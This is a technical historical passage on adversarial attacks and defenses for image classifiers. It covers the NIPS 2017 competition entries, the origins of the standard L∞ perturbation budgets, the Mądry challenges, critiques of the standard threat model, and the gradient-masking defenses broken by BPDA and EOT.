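Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial examples using other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with adversarial ones, generated alternately using the current network and the fixed networks.

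They tested an Inception ResNet v2 on 20 transfer attacks from networks not used in its training. The strongest attack produced an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 44.4% with no defense. They acknowledged that the new network was still not robust to white-box attacks that take several steps or start with a random step.

This network came first among 70 defenses in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the top entries in the final round built on them. Attackers could also download the network and compute gradients on it directly. In the final round, the network came 56th, with an average score of 77.3% and a worst-case score of 1.9%.

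The release clearly helped the attackers, but it does not account for the whole drop, because attacks had improved in the meantime and the images were different. The second-placed attack fooled the released network on 87% of test images at ε = 16/255, because its author, Sangxia Huang, had included it among the networks the attack used. On two similar networks that Huang held back for testing, the attack succeeded on 63% and 58% of images, though the comparison is rough because these had a different architecture.

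### The momentum iterative method

TSAIL modified BIM so that its adversarial examples would transfer better to other networks. BIM almost always fools the network it is computed on, but it tends to follow peculiarities of that network's loss surface that other networks do not share. A one-step attack transfers more often but is weaker on the original network.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this by stepping along a running total of the gradients. With T steps, the update is

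$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues found that transfer worked best near μ = 1.

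Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 5, then 4, then −3. BIM moves the pixel up twice and then down, so it ends one step above its original value. With μ = 1 the running total is 5, 9 and 6, so the momentum method moves the pixel up three times.

Dong and colleagues attribute the better transfer mainly to steadier steps carrying the image past local maxima specific to one network. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger total change in L2, which may itself help. In the example, both methods stay within the same L∞ limit, but the momentum method uses three times as much of it.

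They attacked an ordinary Inception v3 with ε = 16/255 and tried the resulting images on other networks. The table gives the share of these images that each network misclassified.

| Network tested | FGSM | BIM | Momentum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Baseline defense | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

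BIM is more effective than FGSM against the network used to generate the adversarial examples but less effective against all the others, so which attack is stronger depends on the attacker's access to the target network. Adding momentum roughly doubled BIM's transfer rate, but the attack was still ineffective against the baseline defense.

Attacking several networks together helped much more. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits,

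$$\ell(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\ell_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

and computed the loss from the result. In one test they attacked three networks and tried the images on a fourth, Inception v3. Averaging the logits fooled it on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging the probabilities and 81.9% for averaging the losses. When they attacked six networks and held back the baseline defense, the momentum method fooled it on 23.3% of images and BIM on 9.9%.

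The winning untargeted entry worked as follows:

1. Average the logits of eight public networks, including the baseline defense and two other networks with ensemble adversarial training. Seven have equal weight, and an older adversarially trained Inception v3 has a quarter of that weight.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Scale the gradient and add it to the running total, with μ = 1.
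4. Move every pixel by ε/10 in the direction of the total's sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten updates.

For the targeted track, the team lowered the loss for the target class and allowed a single step to change some pixels twice as much as others, or not at all. Its members saw no transfer of targeted examples to unknown networks, so they attacked networks they expected other teams to use. The entry still scored 40.2%, which suggests that many defenses contained those networks.

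Huang's second-place attack also combined several networks. It averaged their gradients over small random distortions of the image, such as a slight tilt or stretch, so that the perturbation did not depend on exact pixel positions. It had the best worst-case score of the untargeted attacks.

The fourth-place team, iwiwi, took a quite different approach, using 128 graphics processors to train a network that turns a photograph directly into an adversarial one, according to Akiba in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. The finished program needed 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's. It often added jigsaw-like patterns, and many classifiers labeled the resulting images as jigsaw puzzles. Another participant later rescored the contest with a method similar to PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, and iwiwi's attack came first. Akiba takes this to mean that it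 did especially well against the top defenses.

### The denoiser guided by high-level features

The winning defense cleaned each image before classifying it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first tried an ordinary denoiser, which learns to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. They found that it removed noise but did not restore the right labels.

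At ε = 16/255, Liao and colleagues' pixel guided denoiser reduced the average difference from the original image by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. However, an Inception v3 classifier was only 13.8% accurate with the denoiser, compared with 14.4% without it. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer, and near the network's output it was almost as large as without the denoiser. Liao and colleagues abbreviated the denoiser's name to PGD, which is also the name of a strong attack in papers from the same year.

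They then changed the training loss. Let x be the original image, x̂ the cleaned one, and f_l the response of layer l in the classifier. The denoiser learns to minimize

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

The cleaned image now only has to produce a response similar to the original's in a deep layer of the classifier, rather than look like the original. With the last convolutional layer as l, accuracy in the same test rose to 67.4%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell only from 76.7% to 76.1%.

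TSAIL built its entry in these steps:

1. Create training images with 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on several networks at once, all with ε = 16/255.
2. Train a denoiser to predict the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it, using the loss above. The classifier's weights stay fixed.
3. Repeat this for four classifiers, two of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training.
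4. Average the logits of the four classifiers, each behind its own denoiser, and choose the class with the highest value.

The word "denoiser" is misleading, because the output of Liao and colleagues' logit-guided denoiser was further from the original image than the adversarial image was. The denoiser removed some of the attacker's noise but also added a perturbation of its own that helped the classifier. This correction depends on the attacks in the training set, which may be why one unfamiliar attack could reduce the entry's accuracy to 11.8%.

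The paper also reports robustness to white-box attacks, though according to a footnote they should be called "oblivious attacks". The attacker had the classifier's gradients but ignored the denoiser in front of it, as happens when a CleverHans user wraps only the classifier.

### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up, team iyswim, did not train anything new. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, reasoned that iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network and one exact pixel grid, so a small random shift might spoil them. They placed two operations in front of the baseline defense:

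1. Resize the image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330.
2. Place it at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels and fill the rest with zeros.

An image of size r fits into the square in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible outcomes is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

For the contest, the team used only sizes from 310 to 330, which left 3,794 possible outcomes. It also added random mirroring, which doubled the number to 7,588. The program averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image. It scored 92.4%, compared with 77.3% for the baseline alone.

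Xie and colleagues also ran CleverHans attacks that partly accounted for the random layers. The table gives the accuracy of two randomized networks after Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

| What the attack was computed on | Inception v3 | Baseline defense |
|---|---|---|
| The network without random layers | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| One fixed size and position | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 21 sizes and positions together | 62.9% | 86.1% |

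Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so even a slight shift may be enough to undo it. This may be why the defense looks nearly perfect in the first two rows. In the third row, the attacker had to find one perturbation that worked for 21 versions of the image, and accuracy on Inception v3 fell by 34 percentage points.

An attacker does not need to cover all 12,528 patterns, a task Xie and colleagues called computationally impossible. The attack in the third row used fewer than 0.2% of them, and an attacker can also draw new random patterns at every step, as ART's expectation over transformation does.

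The fourth-placed defense, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. Berdibekov found that the filter did little to protect ordinary networks. During the contest, other teams developed smoother perturbations, which, according to Berdibekov, could fool defenses of this kind 50% to 60% of the time.

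### Ranking by the average and by the minimum

Suppose two defenses face four attacks and have the following accuracies:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense P | 96% | 95% | 94% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| Defense Q | 70% | 68% | 66% | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Defense P has the higher average, and defense Q has the higher minimum. If six more teams enter weak attacks that leave P at 96% and Q at 70%, the averages rise to 87.6% and 68.4%. P's lead in the average grows from 9 points to 19, while the minimums stay the same. The average therefore depends on how many weak attacks teams submit.

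Each defense's score was an average over 145 attacks, so a single attack had little influence on the ranking. One attack reduced TSAIL's accuracy to 11.8%, but if it had failed on every image, the team's score would have risen only from 95.3% to 95.9%.

The average corresponds to an attacker who picks one of the submitted programs at random, without knowing which defense it will be used against. This could be a fair model of a service that faces many careless attackers. The minimum corresponds to an attacker who has all the programs and knows which one works best on this defense, which is closer to the situation of someone with a specific target and time to prepare.

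Even the minimum assumes that the attacker uses the same program for every image. Foolbox's developers had advised keeping the best result for each image, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big] \;\le\; W(d).$$

Rafael Moraes's worst-case score of 53.6% is an upper bound on that entry's accuracy against all the submitted attacks together, because the score reflects only the single most effective attack. For example, if two attacks each fool a defense on a different 40% of the images, its worst-case score is 60%, but an attacker who runs both and keeps whichever works on each image reduces its accuracy to 20%.

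The entry added random perturbations to each image before passing it to the baseline defense. Tramèr and colleagues point out that defenses with ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. But their network on its own scored 1.9% in the worst case, and TSAIL's entry contained two networks trained the same way, so the training method alone does not explain the 53.6%.

### Attackers who had not seen the defense

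Gradient masking, which often makes a defense look stronger than it is, did not help in this competition because the attackers took their gradients from other networks. To do well, a defense had to withstand perturbations that worked on many networks.

However, a team could achieve this by resizing, filtering or denoising the input to disrupt the transfer, without moving the decision boundary further from the images. Attackers had to submit their programs before seeing the final defenses, so they could not adapt to them. Defenders could not study the final attacks either, so neither side had the advantage that Goodfellow saw in moving second.

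Unlike the other defenses, the baseline was available for anyone to download for about six weeks before the deadline. Its worst-case score of 1.9% is therefore the contest's best evidence about an attacker who knows the network. The other top defenses did not face such an attacker until later. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a follow-up contest, notes that the guided denoiser and the randomization defense both failed in the white-box setting, although they had resisted the transfer attacks of 2017.

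Kurakin and colleagues concluded only that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness in the black-box case. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), by the organizers of a 2018 contest, went further and said the competition had shown ensemble adversarial training to be an effective defense against transfer attacks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the baseline's final score, or with Dong and colleagues' finding that their transfer attack succeeded on 40.3% of images against one network trained this way.

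The same organizers addressed the main limitation of the 2017 format. They argued in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that the real test of a model is an attack designed specifically for it, so they let attackers query the individual models.

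## Default budgets, test images and later contests, 2017 to 2019

The usual L∞ budgets for testing image classifiers became 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 16/255 on ImageNet. All three were in use before the 2017 competition began. At least two came from research papers rather than a library or contest, and those papers gave little explanation for the numbers. Later challenges and contests repeated them. In 2018, some researchers began to question whether such rules described any real attacker.

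### Where the three budgets came from

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to a change smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards differences that small. Their ImageNet example used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit on their network's pixel scale. The same number in the Torchattacks guide probably comes from that example, although the library uses a different pixel scale.

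The later budgets are much larger, so the precision argument doesn't cover them. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for MNIST and justified it in a footnote. They argued that each pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide. They added that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. A budget of 0.25 allows changes from −0.25 to +0.25, which matches that range, while a budget of 0.3 exceeds it.

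The move to 0.3 seems to have happened in 2016. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tried several budgets and reported that at 0.3, 84.24% of altered digits fooled a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, three of its authors, also wrote the first CleverHans report, *cleverhans v0.1* (2016), whose model sentence already had an eps of 0.3. The library's MNIST tutorial, which survives in a copy titled *This tutorial explains how to use CleverHans*, also calls FGSM with 0.3. The paper first appeared in February 2016, eight months before the CleverHans report, but it was revised as late as March 2017, so it is unclear whether the paper or the library used 0.3 first.

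The default budget for CIFAR-10 clearly appeared in a paper first. Goodfellow and colleagues had used ε = 0.1 in 2014, but on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their number is not a fraction of the brightness range. The budget of 8/255 appears to start with Mądry and colleagues in June 2017. They wrote that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, but did not explain why that meant 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST. Their public challenge used the same CIFAR-10 value a few weeks later, and the RobustBench leaderboard eventually adopted it too.

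The ImageNet limit also came from a paper, a July 2016 study of printed adversarial images in which Kurakin and colleagues restricted most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They explained that people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all, and that attacks already cause many errors within this limit. The second reason was about making the experiments practical, not about real attackers, because the researchers needed plenty of successful adversarial images to print and photograph. A year later, the same three researchers made 16/255 the largest budget in their NIPS competition.

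| Data set | Budget | Earliest known source | Reason given | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | *Practical Black-Box Attacks* or CleverHans, 2016 | Nearly binary pixels, but for 0.25 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST challenge |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, June 2017 | None | CIFAR-10 challenge, RobustBench |
| ImageNet | Up to 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues, July 2016 | Looks like slight noise, and attacks succeed | Tramèr and colleagues (as 16/256), NIPS 2017 competition |

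The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* pointed out that even with the same ε, the total perturbation is almost four times as large for its color images of traffic signs, which have 3,072 pixel values, as for MNIST digits, which have 784.

### What a budget of 0.3 tests on MNIST

A budget of 0.3 makes it easy to attack an ordinary MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues reported that FGSM reduced the accuracy of one such network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Defending against changes of this size is also easier than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues observed that in an average MNIST image more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They therefore rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary network. A change of at most 0.3 can alter the rounded value only for pixels in that middle range, about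 47 of the 784.

With rounding, the ordinary network had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 10.7% in its hardest test. Rounding has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack may have missed some errors, but rounding limits how many pixels any attack can flip. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple cleaning step for ImageNet, so a good score on MNIST at 0.3 is weak evidence that a defense will work on photographs.

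They then changed the rules slightly. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees, both networks still classified more than 95% of them correctly. Applying the iterative attack after the rotation reduced accuracy to 65%, and flipping five random pixels as well reduced it to below 50%.

The budget also can't usefully go much above 0.3. Mądry and colleagues criticized a paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. The paper had tested its defense only with FGSM, which doesn't generate such squares.

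Their own network, which they had trained at a budget of 0.3, became much less accurate just beyond that value. A test at 0.3 alone would not reveal this drop. The budget also limited which networks they could train, because networks with too little capacity learned to give every image the same label during adversarial training.

Other authors adopted 0.3 to compare their results with those of this network. *ReabsNet* (2017), which presents a defense that detects and repairs adversarial images, gives fairness as the reason. In its test, an attack that changed any pixel by more than 0.3 counted as a failure, and the original image was restored. This rule disadvantages attacks that minimize the L2 distance, because they do not minimize the largest change to a pixel and may exceed the limit even when an adversarial example exists within it.

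*ReabsNet* also tested Mądry and colleagues' network with a limit of 0.6. At this limit an attacker can turn any image into the same grey square, which the network must always give the same label, so its true robust accuracy can't be much above 11%, the share of the most common digit. All six attacks overestimated it. The most successful left the network with 15% accuracy, and one left it with 100%.

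### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

Mądry's group also invited other researchers to attack its two networks. The MNIST challenge opened in June 2017 and the CIFAR-10 challenge in July, with the same rules apart from the data and the budget. According to *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the procedure was as follows:

1. The group published the network's architecture and training code but kept the trained weights secret. It also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so that anyone could later check that it had not replaced the model.
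2. An entrant altered all 10,000 test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and sent them in as a single file.
3. The group checked that the images stayed within the limit, ran the secret network on them and sent the entrant all of its predictions.
4. The leaderboard ranked the attacks by the accuracy they left, with the lowest at the top.

Entrants submitted finished images instead of programs, so they had no limit on computing time, unlike teams in the NIPS competition. They also received the model's predictions for their images, which let them query it slowly. They could not compute the model's gradients, but they could use the published code to train copies and attack those.

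In October 2017 the group released the MNIST weights, and in November it opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Access | Accuracy left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on an ordinary network | Transfer | 96.81% | June 2017 |
| PGD on three adversarially trained copies | Transfer | 93.54% | July 2017 |
| AdvGAN, a network that generates perturbations | Transfer | 92.76% | September 2017 |
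| PGD, 100 steps | White-box | 92.52% | November 2017 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | White-box | 89.62% | November 2017 |
| Guided Local Attack | White-box | 88.00% | August 2021 |

The best transfer attack was almost as effective as a single run of PGD with full access. Restarting PGD 50 times lowered the accuracy by another 2.9 percentage points, and new attacks over the next four years lowered it by only 1.6 more. This supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD, at least for this network. Someone who ran PGD only once would still have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least 4.5 points. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

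On CIFAR-10 the choice of substitute network mattered more. *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best attack computed on an ordinary network left the secret network with 85.23% accuracy, while the best computed on an adversarially trained copy left 63.39%. All four transfer attacks on the leaderboard were the group's own. After the group released the weights in December 2017, 20 steps of PGD left 47.04%. By August 2018 the best attack left 44.71%, so keeping the weights secret had made the network look almost 19 points more robust.

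Mądry and colleagues hoped later papers on defenses would adopt the same format. The format made attacks easy to compare, because everyone attacked the same network with the same budget. However, an attack earned no credit on the leaderboard for needing a smaller change or for being better in another norm.

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), Sharma and Chen made the second of these objections, that the limit discouraged attacks designed for norms other than L∞. When they dropped the limit, the elastic net attack produced adversarial examples that transferred, although their average L∞ size was high.

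They also tried to retrain the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, but could not train it successfully above 0.3. They found this understandable because such large changes are plainly visible. No training method can help at 0.5 or above, because the attacker can produce the grey square, so only the failure at 0.4 may reflect a limit of adversarial training itself.

### Transfer attacks built on the competition

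After the NIPS competition, anyone could reuse its images, perturbation budget and working defenses. Researchers could therefore compare a new attack with the winning entry without organizing another contest.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, did this with the random resizing and padding from Xie's own second-place defense. The new attack applies them while it computes the perturbation, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact pixel grid. Each step is

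$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(T(x_t;p),\,y)\big)\big\}.$$

Xie and colleagues named their method DI²-FGSM, for "diverse inputs" and "iterative". It uses a function T that, with probability p, resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. Otherwise, T leaves the image unchanged. They set p to 0.5. Adding the momentum method from the winning entry gave M-DI²-FGSM.

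Each attack is named after its components. With p = 0, M-DI²-FGSM becomes the momentum method, called MI-FGSM in the paper. If the momentum factor μ is also 0, it becomes I-FGSM, also known as BIM, and if it then takes only a single step, it becomes FGSM. The table gives each attack's success rate when the adversarial images were computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

| Attack | μ | p | Inception v4 | Baseline defense from the contest |
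|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 0 | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| I-FGSM | 0 | 0 | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| DI²-FGSM | 0 | 0.5 | 35.5% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 0 | 36.6% | 4.7% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 1 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 7.0% |

Either addition alone more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4, and the two together more than quadrupled it. As in Dong and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on a single undefended network seldom fooled the baseline defense.

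The main experiments differed somewhat from the contest. They used ε = 15 and 5,000 ImageNet validation images that every tested network had classified correctly. For the direct comparison, Xie and colleagues attacked the contest's top defenses and official baselines. M-DI²-FGSM succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, 6.6 points more than the winning attack's 66.4%.

The winning attack had scored 78.2% in the contest itself. That was an average over 105 defenses, many of them weak, so the lower figure of 73.0% against a selection of strong defenses does not show that attacks had become less effective. Success rates in this line of research depend on the choice of defenses, and rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same ones.

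The shared tools made such papers easier to write. Xie and colleagues note that CleverHans already contained all of their baseline attacks, so they could use its code. To present a new method, researchers needed only to add one component, choose a new prefix and report a higher average than the previous method. Papers that followed the competition's setup also kept its ban on queries, although the ban came from how the organizers ran the contest and did not describe a particular attacker.

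### Two contests in 2018

The next contests differed in how closely they followed the 2017 rules. CAAD 2018 kept them nearly unchanged, so attackers again had to rely mainly on transfer and stay within an L∞ limit.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held at the same conference as the 2017 competition, changed both the attacker's access to the model and the scoring. According to the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* report, the organizers wanted attacks that need few queries and use only the model's final decision. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had designed the Boundary Attack for these conditions. All three were among the organizers, along with Kurakin from the 2017 contest and Papernot from CleverHans.

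An attack now had to find the smallest change that fooled the model, as in the first version of Foolbox, and smaller changes earned better scores. On AIcrowd's leaderboard for untargeted attacks, *nips 2018 adversarial vision challenge untargeted attack track* (2018), the first two entries scored 1.600 and 1.639. The third scored 2.124, so its changes were about a third larger than the first entry's.

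The new rules also reduced the value of defenses that only disrupt transfer. An attacker who can query the defended model sees immediately when a perturbation has failed and can look for another. To score well, a defense has to ensure that misclassified images lie further from the original, or at least are hard to find with the allowed queries.

### The objection of Gilmer and colleagues

In all of these contests, the attacker received an image and had to make a small change to it. In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* who would actually attack a system this way. Goodfellow, a co-author, had invented FGSM, co-created CleverHans and helped organize the 2017 contest.

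Gilmer and colleagues found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty recent papers on defenses. Under these rules, an attacker perturbs inputs drawn at random from the data, within a fixed budget measured in an Lp norm. They knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system.

They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

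| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Any input that contains the required content | Spam or malware |
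| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker is allowed to change. The standard rules come closest to its first category, changes that people can't notice, which is the only one for which the paper found no convincing real-world case. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate can make visible changes. Spammers design their images from scratch, so the result doesn't have to resemble an original.

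Gilmer and colleagues argued that an Lp norm doesn't describe undetectable changes well. Two images can be the same L2 distance from an original, yet one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but wherever black meets white it changes pixel values by their full range, which is 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. Raising ε enough to include that shift would also allow changes that anyone could see.

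Many papers cited the risk that someone would alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that such a person could knock the sign down or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign. The researchers doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

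In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the network misclassified 4.8% of unmodified images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. Robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn images, but an attacker who can choose the image needs only one that the network gets wrong. Adversarial training more than doubled the share of unmodified images that such an attacker could use.

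The standard rules were also hard to apply correctly. Three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 defenses in total were less robust than their inventors reported. Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check for what they called hardness inversion, in which a defense appears to do better against a stronger attacker. Warning signs include a higher score against white-box attacks than black-box ones, and a higher score when any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker than when only one specific label does. Such a result usually means the attack got stuck.

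The count of more than fifty papers shows how uniform the tests had become, but not that researchers left out other tests because the libraries lacked them. CleverHans v2.1.0 documented no rotation attack, but Tramèr and colleagues rotated their digits anyway, which any common image program can do. They still left an evaluation with several kinds of perturbation to future work. There is more direct evidence that the shared rules narrowed the choice of attacks. *ReabsNet* adopted another group's limit to make its comparison fair, and Sharma and Chen had to set aside the MNIST challenge's limit to show what their attack could do.

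### The case for small changes and the unrestricted contest

Supporters of the standard rules can answer that small perturbations are a minimal case. Let S be the set of changes an attacker may make, and let S′ be a larger set that includes all of S. Then robust accuracy cannot be higher under the larger set:

$$S \subseteq S' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{RA}(S') \le \mathrm{RA}(S).$$

Carlini and colleagues used an informal version of this argument in their 2019 guide. In 2017, a year before the objection appeared, Mądry and colleagues had described robustness to a well-defined class of attackers as a "stepping stone". A small-norm test is also easy to check, because a program can confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε, and the correct label is the label of the original image.

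This is a good reason to reject models that fail the test but a weaker reason to train models to pass it, because a high score under S doesn't guarantee one under S′, as the rotated digits showed. The inequality also holds only for a single model. When adversarial training raises accuracy under small changes but lowers it on ordinary images, comparing networks trained with and without it under S doesn't show which is better under S′.

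*Unrestricted adversarial examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change an image. The task is to tell birds from bicycles. The attacker may submit any image that clearly shows one of the two, and wins if the model confidently gives the wrong answer. The defender's model may decline to answer when unsure, but must still do well on a set of clear, ordinary pictures.

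Without a norm, no program can decide whether an attack is valid, because a heavily altered photograph of a bird may or may not still show a bird. The organizers therefore planned to have several people label each image and to discard any image on which the labelers disagreed. This makes each evaluation slower and more expensive than measuring a distance, and it excludes ambiguous pictures, which a real attacker could use.

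Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues held a warm-up with fixed attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* lists 1,000 images made by SPSA within an L∞ limit, 1,000 made by searching over spatial changes, and 100 made by the Boundary Attack within an L2 limit. Two of the three attacks followed the standard rule of limiting the size of the perturbation, and both were available in the shared libraries. Brown and colleagues planned to start the contest only after defenses had conclusively solved these attacks, so even they treated small perturbations as the first thing a model had to withstand.

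Each model was scored at 80% coverage, so it could decline to classify the 20% of images it was least confident about. Under this rule, an ordinary network that Google Brain entered in October 2018 correctly classified 98.8% of clean images but only 2.5% of images in the hardest of the other tests.

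## Defenses that passed the standard attacks and then failed, 2018 to 2020

Nearly all of the white-box attacks in the libraries follow a gradient, so a defense can stop them by masking the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Between 2018 and 2020, a small group of researchers re-tested more than twenty published defenses that had resisted the usual attacks and found that most added little or no robustness.

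### A rounding step that stops every gradient attack

The three-input classifier from earlier has the score s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.55 and gives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) the label A. Without a defense, FGSM reaches the boundary at ε = 0.10. Suppose a defender rounds each input value down to a multiple of 1/7 before classification. The classifier then receives (3/7, 2/7, 4/7), and the score is 0.31, so the label is still A.

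A tiny change to any input leaves the rounded values unchanged, so all three derivatives are zero. FGSM and BIM therefore return the original input. L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's attack can only minimize the distance to the original input, so they stay there too. DeepFool would have to divide by zero, and JSMA finds no input to change. PGD moves to its random starting point and stays there. With ε = 0.08, that point is adversarial about 3% of the time.

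But the input (0.42, 0.48, 0.52) is 0.08 away from the original in L∞, and rounding turns it into (2/7, 3/7, 3/7), which has a score of −0.19 and the label B. The smallest successful change is just over 0.071, compared with 0.10 without the defense. Rounding has therefore made the original input easier to attack, even though every gradient attack on the standard list now fails or depends on luck.

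The attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1, 0.5) again, and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.08 produces (0.42, 0.48, 0.52).

### Seven of nine defenses at one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied this idea to the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine described a way of detecting adversarial examples that its inventors had not meant as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

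The gradients were useless for one of three reasons. Some defenses contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was wrong for the next. The rest ran an image through a long loop of computations, in which gradients become extremely small or extremely large.

For a blocked step g in front of a classifier f, the repair is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to get the prediction but replaces g with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If g(x) is close to x, as with most steps that clean up an image, the replacement can simply be x itself:

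$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the real g had to stay in the forward computation. When they replaced it there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws t₁, …, tₙ of the random choice:

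$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which ART later offered as a wrapper, averages gradients over random draws. Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, and its original evaluation used only single-step attacks. An attack that averaged gradients over ten draws reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 8/255.

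| Defense | Data set | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
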